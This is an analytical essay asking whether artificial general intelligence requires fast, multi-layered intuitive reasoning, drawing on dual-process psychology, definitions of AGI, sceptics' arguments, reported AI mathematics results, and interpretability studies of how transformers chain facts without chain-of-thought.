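# Does artificial general intelligence need higher-order intuitive reasoning?

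## What "higher-order", "intuitive" and "necessary" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable people across the full range of cognitive work. Estimates of when it will arrive vary widely, and part of the disagreement concerns the ability to solve a problem with several layers correctly and immediately, without writing out the steps. People use this ability almost without noticing, for example when they sense in a meeting that one colleague wants another to think the boss is pleased. Some writers hold that general intelligence is impossible without it, and that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, cannot learn it reliably. If they are right, AGI is further off than recent progress suggests.

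"Higher-order intuitive reasoning" will do as a label for the ability, but it is not a standard term and has no settled definition. Related terms are also used inconsistently. The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (LLM stands for large language model) notes that what one author calls "system II thinking", another calls "reasoning", "planning" or "intelligence". The essay itself is about careful step-by-step thought in new situations, which is close to the opposite of intuition. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) also describes sequential reasoning as the "hard requirement for AGI", and links it to the conscious weighing of ideas rather than the unconscious process that produces them. Two people can therefore agree that a model "cannot reason" but have quite different failures in mind.

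### Intuitive and explicit reasoning

Psychologists have long distinguished thoughts that come automatically from thoughts that take effort. Daniel Kahneman, who did much to popularise the distinction, illustrated it with two arithmetic problems. Most adults cannot help knowing that 2 + 2 = 4, but to work out that 17 × 24 = 408 they have to recall a procedure learned at school and follow its steps while holding the partial results in memory. In *Two Systems in the Mind*, Kahneman (2012) wrote that the easy answer "happens to you", whereas the hard one is something you have to do. He called the automatic mode System 1 and the effortful mode System 2, labels he borrowed from Keith Stanovich and Richard West. Long practice can make even a hard skill automatic, so *Of 2 Minds*, a chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, gives examples of System 1 that range from reading billboards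 to a chess master finding a strong move.

The two-system picture is a simplification. Kahneman himself called the systems "fictitious characters" and said that neither is located in a distinct part of the brain. Sherman and Klein (2023) go further in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, arguing that the approach does not describe behaviour accurately.

For layered problems, the most important question in this dispute is whether some answers cannot be reached by intuition at all. In one example, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from either a tray of 10 marbles, 1 of them red, or a tray of 100, 9 of them red. The small tray gives better odds (10% against 9%), yet people often choose the large one because it holds more red marbles. On the traditional account, people respond to the number of red marbles intuitively but can take the ratio into account only by deliberating.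 De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed the evidence for divisions of this kind in logical, moral and social reasoning and found no solid basis for them. Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which people first answer very quickly and then answer again after plenty of time, as Aliya Dewey explains in a commentary on the article. The quick answer is supposed to show what they can do without deliberating. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, replied that research on how people work out one another's thoughts provides abundant evidence for such a division. Because the question is unresolved, it is safer to use "intuitive" for the way someone reached an answer on a given occasion than for a class of problems.

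The same contrast has a fairly concrete counterpart in language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, the network runs once from input to output through a fixed number of layers, which is called a forward pass. A model that has to answer immediately must fit all its reasoning into one forward pass. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Each step it writes becomes part of the input to later passes, so the model can build on its earlier results, much as a person does with pencil and paper.

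Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put both modes into one scheme. Given a question $x$, a model $\pi$ first produces a trace of $M$ intermediate steps, and then an answer $a$ that depends on the question and the trace:

$$z_{1:M} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:M})$$

Reasoning is explicit if the steps $z$ come out as text and implicit if they stay in the network's internal states. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, count reasoning as implicit only when it happens in a single forward pass. Some awkward cases fall between the two definitions. *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a model revises its internal states several times before it writes anything. This is implicit under Li and colleagues' definition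 but not under Yao and colleagues'. Filler is also hard to classify. A tester can put a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the network extra positions at which to compute but no written steps to read back.

Intuitive reasoning can be defined, for both people and machines, as reaching an answer without writing out or consciously working through intermediate steps. Explicit reasoning goes through such steps. For a language model, the clear case of intuition is an answer from one forward pass. Li and colleagues compare implicit reasoning to silent thought, but silent thought can also be deliberate, as when a person multiplies 17 by 24 in their head. Similarly, a long chain of thought is explicit even if the developer hides it from the user, because the model still reads every word.

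### Four kinds of order

The "order" of a problem is the number of layers in it, where each layer depends on the one below. "Higher-order" means second order or above. This definition doesn't specify what the layers are, and there are at least four candidates.

| Layers of | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | At what age did Alexander Pushkin die? (37) | Which US state's number in joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death? (Nebraska) | What is the state flower of the state whose number equals Pushkin's age at death? (goldenrod) |
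| Beliefs | Mary thinks the chips are fresh. | The cashier thinks that Mary thinks the chips are fresh. | The manager thinks that the cashier thinks that Mary thinks the chips are fresh. |
| Relations | The letters in AA are the same; the letters in CD differ. | AA goes with BB, because both are pairs of identical letters. AA does not go with CD. | The match between AA and BB is like the match between CD and EF, though one is of identical pairs and the other of differing pairs. |
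| Judgements about one's own reasoning | "No gorilla crossed the court." | "I'm sure of that. I would have seen it." | "My feeling of being sure is a poor guide while I'm busy counting." |

The third-order Pushkin question comes from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which tested models on questions they had to answer without a chain of thought. Researchers call each fact retrieved in sequence a hop. The question is third-order because a model needs the number to find the state, and the state to find the flower. Other questions need several facts that don't depend on each other. To add the age at which Rosalind Franklin died to the number of crusades, for example, a model can retrieve both facts in parallel. Greenblatt found that models were better at sums of this kind than at questions with dependent facts.

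Order also depends on what the solver already has in memory. "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" looks like two hops, but writers introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th president so often that the phrase is almost a second name for him, which leaves something like one hop. Greenblatt tried to exclude such questions because a solver can answer them correctly without the reasoning under test. The same difficulty arises with human experts. A beginner at chess would have to work through the moves to find mate in three, but a master may see it at a glance, either by reasoning through several layers very fast or by recognising a familiar pattern in one step. The correct answer alone doesn't show which happened, and this is a problem for nearly every test of higher-order intuition.

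The example of Mary and her chips comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper's version is first-order. The chips in a can are mouldy, Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the question is whether she is likely to know about the mould. The answer is no. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to others. By convention, the order counts only the people in the story, so the problem is first-order even though someone who answers it has a belief about Mary's belief.

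Relations are more abstract because two relations can match even when the things they relate are different. AA and BB share no letters, but they match because each repeats a single letter. Ordinary analogies are second-order in this sense because they compare relations. "Puppy is to dog as kitten is to cat" compares two relations, each between a young animal and its adult.

The gorilla comes from an experiment by Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons, which Kahneman retells. Viewers watch a film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Halfway through, a woman in a gorilla suit crosses the court and is in view for nine seconds. About half the viewers miss her, and those who do are at first certain that she was not there. Their first-order judgement is wrong, and so is their second-order judgement about how far to trust it. Kahneman says we are "blind to our blindness".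 Psychologists call knowledge of one's own thinking metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also includes the ability to monitor and control that thinking. In metacognition all the layers belong to one mind, whereas each new layer in a chain of beliefs usually adds another person.

A system that has one of the four abilities may lack the others. It might chain three facts but fail to detect when its answers are wrong, so calling a system capable of "third-order reasoning" means little without saying which ability is third-order.

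### Three meanings of "necessary"

In the strongest sense of "necessary", higher-order intuition is part of the definition of AGI. A system without it would not count as AGI, whatever else it could do, just as a married man does not count as a bachelor. No experiment could overturn this claim, so the only thing left to argue about is whether the definition is a good one.

A practical claim, which is easier to test, is that some of the work AGI must do requires layered intuition, for example because there is no time for anything slower. This is plainly true of people in daily life. Kahneman thought System 2 "much too slow and inefficient" to take over routine decisions from System 1. Machines face deadlines too. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. But a machine may write out its steps far faster than a person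 can, so what is true of people may not be true of machines. A system that did all the work in time by explicit reasoning would refute the claim.

A still weaker, conditional claim is that AGI needs the results that layered intuition gives people, but needs the intuition itself only if nothing else can deliver them. Written reasoning is the obvious substitute, and software tools are another. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a substitute counts. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness, as when developers use a model's capacity to take in very long texts to compensate for its lack of long-term memory. They regard these workarounds as brittle, but an engineer might not mind as long as the product works.

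Arguments about AGI can shift between these meanings. A model might fail to connect a chain of four facts when it must answer immediately, but succeed when it can write out the steps first. If the definition of AGI includes answering such questions immediately, the model lacks an ability that is necessary in the definitional sense. In the conditional sense, the same result suggests that AGI doesn't need that ability for this task.

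### Definitions of AGI

The answer therefore depends largely on what AGI means. The earliest use of the term that Burnell and colleagues record is from 1997, when Mark Gubrud described systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition sets a standard of performance that includes speed, but a system that wrote out its reasoning would still meet it if it were fast enough.

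Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a measurable definition of AGI. They define it as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. They take their list of skills from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. The list has ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, working memory and visual processing. Each is worth 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

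Hendrycks and colleagues put layered problems mostly under what they call on-the-spot reasoning. Four of its ten points are for induction, which they test with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver has to compare relations to find the rule behind a grid of figures. Two points are for theory of mind and require human-level accuracy on two sets of questions (87.5% on one, 85.4% on the other). GPT-5 got both theory-of-mind points and two of the four for induction. But they describe on-the-spot reasoning as "deliberate" control of attention, so a system may work slowly. Speed is a separate ability with its own 10%, tested with simple tasks such as reading a passage or picking the larger of 5.11 and 5.9. A system could reach 100% by working through the layered problems in writing and answering the simple ones quickly, so the definition makes some higher-order reasoning necessary, but not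 higher-order intuition.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not include fast layered judgement in their list of abilities, or written reasoning among their examples of contortions. One could object that this reads the proposal too literally. They say they want to find out whether AI has the underlying abilities that people have, and they distrust tests that a system can pass by compensating, so adding fast layered judgement might fit the spirit of the proposal.

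Burnell and colleagues also have ten faculties, but they count metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties, and they compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. In their view, a system that lagged behind people in any one faculty would fail to match the generality of human intelligence. The standard therefore includes knowledge of one's own thinking, but a system can acquire that knowledge by any mechanism, because the framework covers only what a system accomplishes. Response speed is measured separately from the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues also say that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning, which puts some of what people call intuition outside the reasoning faculty.

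None of these definitions alone makes higher-order intuition necessary. A stricter definition could, by requiring AGI to reach its answers the way people do or by adding layered problems with time limits too short for written steps. Under the existing definitions, anyone who calls the ability necessary has to identify work that people do by layered intuition and that a machine could not do any other way.

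## The argument that general intelligence requires it

The work that writers most often point to is original research. Someone trying to discover something new has no procedure to follow, and often can't explain afterwards where the decisive idea came from. This suggests an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI must be able to do open-ended work such as original research.
2. That work depends on higher-order intuition.
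3. Explicit reasoning cannot replace the intuition.
4. Deep learning cannot acquire the intuition reliably.
5. Therefore AGI needs a new method.

No single author defends all four premises, and the writers who come closest disagree about what the missing ability is. Listing the premises is useful mainly because it shows that the argument needs all of them. If AGI need not do research, it can manage without an ability that only research requires. If research doesn't require the intuition, or if written steps can replace it, a system built with today's methods might still do research. If deep learning can acquire the intuition, more training could be enough. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and the four are independent, the chance that all are true is only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. Even if the argument fails, AGI might need a new method for some unrelated reason.

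### A generator without an assessor

An early version of the idea appeared in February 2019, just after OpenAI published samples of text by GPT-2, a predecessor of today's models. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) reported that the samples looked entirely normal when she skimmed them, but that she found inconsistencies when she read carefully. A fake press release named a species of unicorn after its distinctive horn, then gave the animals four horns in the next sentence. In a pastiche of *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a human who wasn't concentrating. She thought machine learning could match people's effortless pattern recognition, but generally not their effortful attention, which includes explicit reasoning.

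Six years later, Rafael Harth's *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* turned this observation into a theory of what language models lack. Harth thinks the brain has separate modules for generating thoughts and for assessing them. The generator unconsciously produces whatever pops into a person's head. The assessor works consciously, as when someone thinks an idea over and gradually realises that it is worse than it seemed. He thinks language models have a very good generator but no specialised assessor, and that most tests don't reveal this gap because they mostly measure generation. He recalls that even on most questions in an IQ test, he either saw the answer immediately or never got it.

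The gap matters for sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. Harth gives the example of a puzzle that he doubts any person could solve in a single step. Seven numbered cards lie in a circle. Four cards in a row each have two neighbours that show the same number as each other. The other three each have neighbours that show different numbers. What could the seven numbers be?

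A tempting first thought is to repeat one number. But giving four adjacent cards matching neighbours in this way takes six equal cards in a row, and the seventh card then sits between two equal cards as well, which makes five. It helps to write down what the conditions mean. Let $x_1$ to $x_7$ be the numbers, and let cards 2 to 5 be the four with matching neighbours. Then

$$x_1 = x_3, \quad x_2 = x_4, \quad x_3 = x_5, \quad x_4 = x_6$$

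Cards 1, 3 and 5 therefore share one number, $a$, and cards 2, 4 and 6 share another, $b$. Card 7 is still free, so call its number $c$. The two neighbours of each card must differ, so $a \neq c$ from card 6, $a \neq b$ from card 7, and $b \neq c$ from card 1. Any three different numbers work, for example 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.

Harth gave the puzzle to a series of models. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning and occasionally got the answer right. A later DeepSeek model checked its conclusions and started again when they failed. It found the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong answer. R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, solved the puzzle. According to Harth, a generator can reason in sequence by reading back its own output, but one wrong step ruins the chain unless something catches it.

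The puzzle is weak support for premise 2, because explicit steps are enough to solve it and a quick hunch goes wrong. Harth concedes in a footnote that one can solve it without creativity by starting with seven different letters, going through the four equations in any order, and changing one letter each time to make the equation true.

Harth divides sequential reasoning into three nested types and expects trouble with the harder ones. Type A is sequential reasoning of any kind, such as noticing that a chess move allows checkmate. Type B is the part of type A in which nobody can easily verify the result, such as deciding, without a chess program, to pull back a bishop so that it can guard against that checkmate later. Type C is the part of type B in which the reasoner invents a concept, such as "dietary fibre", which groups many different molecules and makes nutrition easier to think about.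 In early 2025 Harth thought that language models could do a little of type A, were worse at type B, and perhaps could not do type C at all.

Type C is the part of this theory closest to higher-order intuition. Harth observes that people are bad at long chains of reasoning, yet their work can rest on hundreds or thousands of steps because earlier thinkers packed those steps into concepts. A mathematician can prove a fact about a whole class of algebraic structures in two lines by citing a theorem called Pontryagin duality, because the concepts already contain nearly all of the argument. Someone who has absorbed the concepts can use the reasoning behind them without working through it again, much as the chess master sees mate in three.

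Harth admits that the two-module model has "a shaky foundation". One commenter objected that the human brain doesn't use two completely different architectures, and asked why a kind of network that already handles games, vision and language couldn't also handle assessment. Harth agreed that this was probably a crux, and said he probably wouldn't think assessment was so hard to build if he didn't believe that the brain has a great deal of specialised machinery for it.

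### Unconscious insight

Taylor Lunt, also writing in 2025, locates the gap almost exactly where Harth sees a strength. Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking from deep thinking. Shallow thinking includes blurting out whatever comes to mind in conversation, but also any conscious manipulation of information, however laborious, such as long arithmetic. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. It produces good jokes and brilliant ideas, and feels to the thinker like taking dictation from a muse. In Kahneman's terms, all of System 2 and part of System 1 are shallow, while deep thinking is a kind of System 1 thinking applied to a hard problem.

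Lunt also defends premise 3, that explicit steps can't replace deep thinking. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure for writing funny jokes, and Lunt suspects that any such procedure would have to try too many combinations to be practical. The unconscious mind somehow explores many of them in parallel. Lunt argues that language models are poorly designed for this kind of search, but offers no measurements. The view comes from using the models on real programming problems and getting a feel for where they fail, and Lunt acknowledges that it is a guess.

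The two theories differ on a task such as writing a joke, which requires coming up with candidates and noticing which ones are funny. Harth thinks language models are already superhuman at coming up with thoughts but poor at assessing them. Lunt thinks they have become good at conscious, logical work but remain terrible at finding the idea. Both sceptics expect language models to fall short, but their reasons differ, so they don't corroborate each other. A model that learned to catch its own mistakes would largely answer Harth's objection without addressing Lunt's. Only Lunt's theory is directly about intuition, and it doesn't distinguish layers of intuition. Getting from "deep" to "higher-order" intuition requires the further premise that making a new connection between two subjects usually means seeing that relations in one match relations in the other.

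*System 3 thinking* (2025), a blog post, describes something close to Lunt's deep thinking. Its example is a problem that someone struggles with for days and then solves while walking the dog. Psychologists call this incubation. The simplest of several mechanisms that might explain it is that the brain runs an ordinary chain of reasoning for a long time outside awareness. If that is right, a machine could do the same thing in writing, and premise 3 would be false. The author doubts this explanation and prefers the idea that the brain keeps learning while it works on a problem, whereas developers freeze a language model's weights after training. The author also doubts that insight has its own mechanism, because evolution would have had difficulty producing a separate system that people use so rarely.

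*LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, takes the idea of an intuitive jump from a letter Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine. Einstein described discovery as a cycle in which the scientist jumps by intuition from experience to axioms, then deduces consequences from them. Zahavy argues that AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly mastering deduction (formal proof), but has no mechanism for abduction (coming up with a new explanation). He also argues that an influential theory of creativity as data compression can't account for general relativity, because Einstein had so few relevant observations to compress. Zahavy's argument is probably the clearest statement of premise 2, since the jump comes before there is anything to reason about step by step.

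### Originating an idea

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made a broader claim in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long written exchange with Abram Demski about why they disagreed so much on when advanced AI would arrive. He sees the question of whether AGI is near as a question about the ability to come up with "originary" ideas. An idea is originary if the person who has it is its source, even if others have come up with it independently. He argues that small children mostly work out the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word to it, whereas a language model takes the concept from people who already had it.

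Benson-Tilsen also suggests why training on text might not supply this reasoning. Mathematicians publish finished proofs but rarely describe their false starts or the small hunches that led them to drop one approach and try another. A model trained on published proofs therefore gets the results without the process behind them. He infers that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. He allows that the first AGI might use deep learning in every component, so the "new method" in the conclusion could be a new design built from deep learning. That is a much weaker claim than saying deep learning is a dead end.

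Demski replied that current models are "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative". He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which language models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski saw this as a small case of learning a new concept from examples. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only attached a name to ideas they already had. Demski suspected that he and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about the word "creative" more than about the experiment. He also worried about a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, because without a fixed standard for creativity, people can always redefine it as whatever machines can't yet do.

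Demski's other reply, to premise 1, is that AI might not need much creativity of its own to bring about systems that have it. He gave the example of a professor whose overall design for an artificial mind takes several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try out every neglected idea in the field and learn from the results. Benson-Tilsen agreed that automation would speed up the relevant research, but thought a speedup of much more than a factor of two was unlikely. Most people never have the kind of idea he has in mind, and a lucky few have one. Even if Demski is right that uncreative systems could help people find a new method, AGI may still need one.

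### Whether AGI has to do research, and whether people can

Premise 1 depends on whom AGI has to match. Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues compare AGI with adults, most of whom never do original research. If AGI has to do every kind of cognitive work, that includes research, because some people do it for a living. Some proposed standards are higher still. *The Einstein test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would like to see whether a model that knows only the physics of 1905 could arrive at special relativity. Hardly any physicist would have met that standard.

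People often fail much easier tests. Constantin interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright to her, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem. Some of her acquaintances looked for flaws in GPT-2's text and found none. She also noticed that her own attention lapsed easily. She found a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, obviously absurd, but one about video games, which didn't, seemed fine to her. Lunt goes further and guesses that about 90% of human thinking is no better than autocomplete.

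One can answer that these people have the ability but weren't using it. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a forum post, argues that practically everyone has the algorithm for general intelligence but that the brain's limited computing power holds it back. Benson-Tilsen's example of children forming the concept of a chair fits this answer well, because on his account every child originates ideas. But it also lowers the standard a long way. If forming that concept is enough, a machine can meet the standard without being able to discover relativity. Making relativity the standard would mean that premise 1 requires something nearly all people lack. The argument is most persuasive if the everyday ability and the rare one differ only in degree, which none of these authors shows.

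Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think AGI does not have to resemble human intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of both. They reject any single scale of intelligence because there are so many kinds of goal and no principled way to weigh one against another. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same subject.

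Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a foolish mistake is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Image-recognition systems can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, and critics have taken such errors as evidence that the systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 study of pictures altered in ways that people can't see but that make a system misclassify them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the systems were responding consistently to real features of the images that human eyes don't pick up. Two lineages of animals can evolve flight separately, with different wings that fail in different conditions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that two kinds of mind can similarly reach mostly the same results by different means and make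 different mistakes.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers a missing faculty from a handful of silly answers, as sceptics about language models often do. It is weaker against premise 2, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel are discussing failure on a single task or a small range of tasks. If premise 2 is right, a system without higher-order intuition would fail across the whole of research. Their view doesn't favour optimists either, since they hold that excellent results on one kind of task can't establish broad ability, and they would rather give up the category of AGI than say it has been achieved.

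### Whether research depends on layered intuition

Human researchers clearly rely on hunches, but that isn't enough to establish Premise 2, because a machine may reach the same result by a method no person would use. Chess players long relied on a feel for the position, and then programs beat the best of them by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Whether research is different remains an open question, on which work in mathematics provided a lot of evidence in 2026.

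In August 2025, Mind Matters, an outlet sceptical of AI, named several famous unsolved problems and wrote that settling any one of them without human assistance would be "a definitive demonstration of AI creativity". One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the day after the announcement that the steps were valid.

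*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of who did what, which bears directly on premise 2. Alpöge started himself and Claude on combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the right analogue of that setting. From there, he wrote, Claude "began to leave me in awe". The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which settles a related problem for objects called function fields. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out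 of their chairs".

This was not the unaided proof that Mind Matters had asked for. But Claude, a product of deep learning, did a substantial part of some very original research, and at least one of the premises fails for that part. If the part didn't depend on higher-order intuition, premise 2 is false of it. If Claude did it through explicit steps, premise 3 is false of it. If deep learning had acquired the intuition, that would be evidence against premise 4, at least if it can do so reliably. Alpöge's account doesn't give enough information to tell which of these happened.

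A defender of the argument can say that only the human part needed intuition, since Alpöge chose the simplified setting and recognised its analogue. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) cautions that researchers who report discoveries made with AI often leave out the transcripts of their conversations with it, without which nobody else can tell where an idea came from.

The defence is harder to apply to the unit distance problem, a seemingly elementary geometry question that asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had proposed an upper limit. Physics World reported that in 2026 a model at OpenAI used ideas from algebraic number theory to find arrangements that exceed it. That is a useful new connection between distant subjects, which is very nearly how Lunt defines deep thinking. Human intuition can also lead mathematicians to overlook an approach.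 Nature quoted the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, who compared another AI proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such results aren't proofs in the sense that matters, because a proof should give people insight and understanding. This is a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't save premise 2, which is about what it takes to find a result. An unreadable proof can still contain good ideas, and Alpöge could explain at least one of Claude's ideas to other mathematicians in a sentence.

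The better reason not to generalise from mathematics is that a computer can check a proof. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says that the corporate world sees combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence. In Harth's terms, Lean can serve as an assessor for a model that has only a generator. Most research has nothing like Lean. A historian with a new interpretation, or a biologist deciding which of ten projects to spend the next five years on, gets little feedback, and it comes late. Harth had put mathematics problems in his easiest category because their solutions can be checked, so the results of 2026 count against his argument less than they may seem to.

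Type C is also still open. Aschieri, in *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?* (2026), grants that the best models have "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, and asks whether they have the "synthetic" kind, which creates general concepts that are worth having in their own right. Harth had already singled out concept creation in early 2025, and Benson-Tilsen did so later that year, so raising it now, after a year of famous proofs, doesn't seem to be the retreat that Demski warned about. Benson-Tilsen predicted that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't, on their own, come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their colleagues' concepts, or do insightful science. Claude's use of theta lifts may be a step towards creating such concepts, but it was one idea inside one proof, and Alpöge was there to steer.

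## Chaining two or three facts without writing them down

Claude was free to write out its reasoning while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't infer from the proof how much it could have done without written steps. Researchers test this by asking a model questions that require several facts in sequence and making it answer immediately. Most of these questions have two hops, meaning they chain two facts. One of Greenblatt's questions is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, so the model has to begin its answer with "radon" and fails if it mentions Tesla's age first.

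The number 86 is in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that answers correctly has either found the number internally or reached radon by a shortcut. Much of the work in this field goes into ruling out shortcuts. The test covers only layers of facts, but it bears directly on the claim that deep learning can't learn layered intuition reliably, because two dependent facts are about the simplest layered problem there is.

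### What has to happen inside the network

Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer works on what the layers below have produced. Earlier research suggests that a transformer keeps any given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. To answer the Tesla question in one forward pass, the network therefore has to do roughly the following:

1. Early layers retrieve 86 from "the age at which Tesla died".
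2. Middle layers carry 86 to the end of the question, where the answer has to come out.
3. Later layers retrieve radon from 86.

This can go wrong even when the model has both facts. Suppose the network stores Tesla's age at death in layer 20 and the name of element 86 in layer 10. By the time it has found 86, layer 10 has already run, and later layers can't pass results back to earlier ones. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts sat at random depths, two of them would be in the right order half the time. By the same reasoning, the chance that $n$ facts would be in the right order is $1/n!$, which is 1/6 for three facts and 1/24 for four.

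A network can get around the problem by storing a fact more than once. For the Tesla question, it needs "element 86 is radon" late in the pass, after it has found 86. For "At what temperature does element 86 boil?", it needs the same fact early, so that later layers can look up radon's boiling point. A copy in layer 10 might be too early for the Tesla question and one in layer 30 too late for the boiling point, but with both copies the network could answer both questions. A written step makes the later copy unnecessary, because once the model has written "86", it starts again from the bottom layer with 86 in its input.

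Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six open models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. To see what a model had computed by a given layer, they copied its internal state at that layer into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. For prompts that Llama 2 13B completed correctly, the middle answer first became readable at about layer 8 of 40 on average, and the final answer at about layer 17.

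They then took prompts on which a model failed even though it could answer each half separately. They recorded the internal state at a later layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the recorded state at an earlier layer, in effect giving the network a second pass through its lower layers. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. Some of these successes may be luck, because they tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. Still, the result suggests that many of the failures happened because the layers the model needed had already run.

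Timing doesn't fully explain the failures. In Llama 3 8B, the middle answer appeared about three layers later in failures than in successes, but in Llama 2 13B there was hardly any difference. Biran and colleagues expect that models also use other pathways, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops line up with the layers in this way.

### The first hop improved and the second did not

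In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model fails to combine two facts it can state separately. The gap didn't shrink as models grew. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tried to find out which hop, or step in the chain of facts, failed. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They measured each hop inside the network instead of counting correct answers.

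For the first hop, they wanted to know whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" brought Stevie Wonder to mind, so to speak. They took the internal state $x^l$ after layer $l$ and converted it into probabilities for the next token, as though layer $l$ were the last. The score is the log probability of the first token of the singer's name:

$$\text{EntRec}^l = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

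Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an internal state into a score for every possible token. Yang and colleagues then replaced the song with "Thriller", which Stevie Wonder didn't sing, and checked whether the score was higher with the right song. At the best layer, it was higher 71% of the time in the smallest model, 72% in the middle one and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

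For the second hop, they nudged the internal state in whichever direction raised the score fastest:

$$\hat{x}^l = x^l + \alpha \, \nabla_{x^l} \text{EntRec}^l$$

If the network uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, then a small nudge towards Stevie Wonder should bring its answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened 64% of the time in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest, and chance was again 50%. Larger models were better at finding the middle answer but no better at using it. Yang and colleagues thought this might indicate a fundamental limitation of the architecture or the training method.

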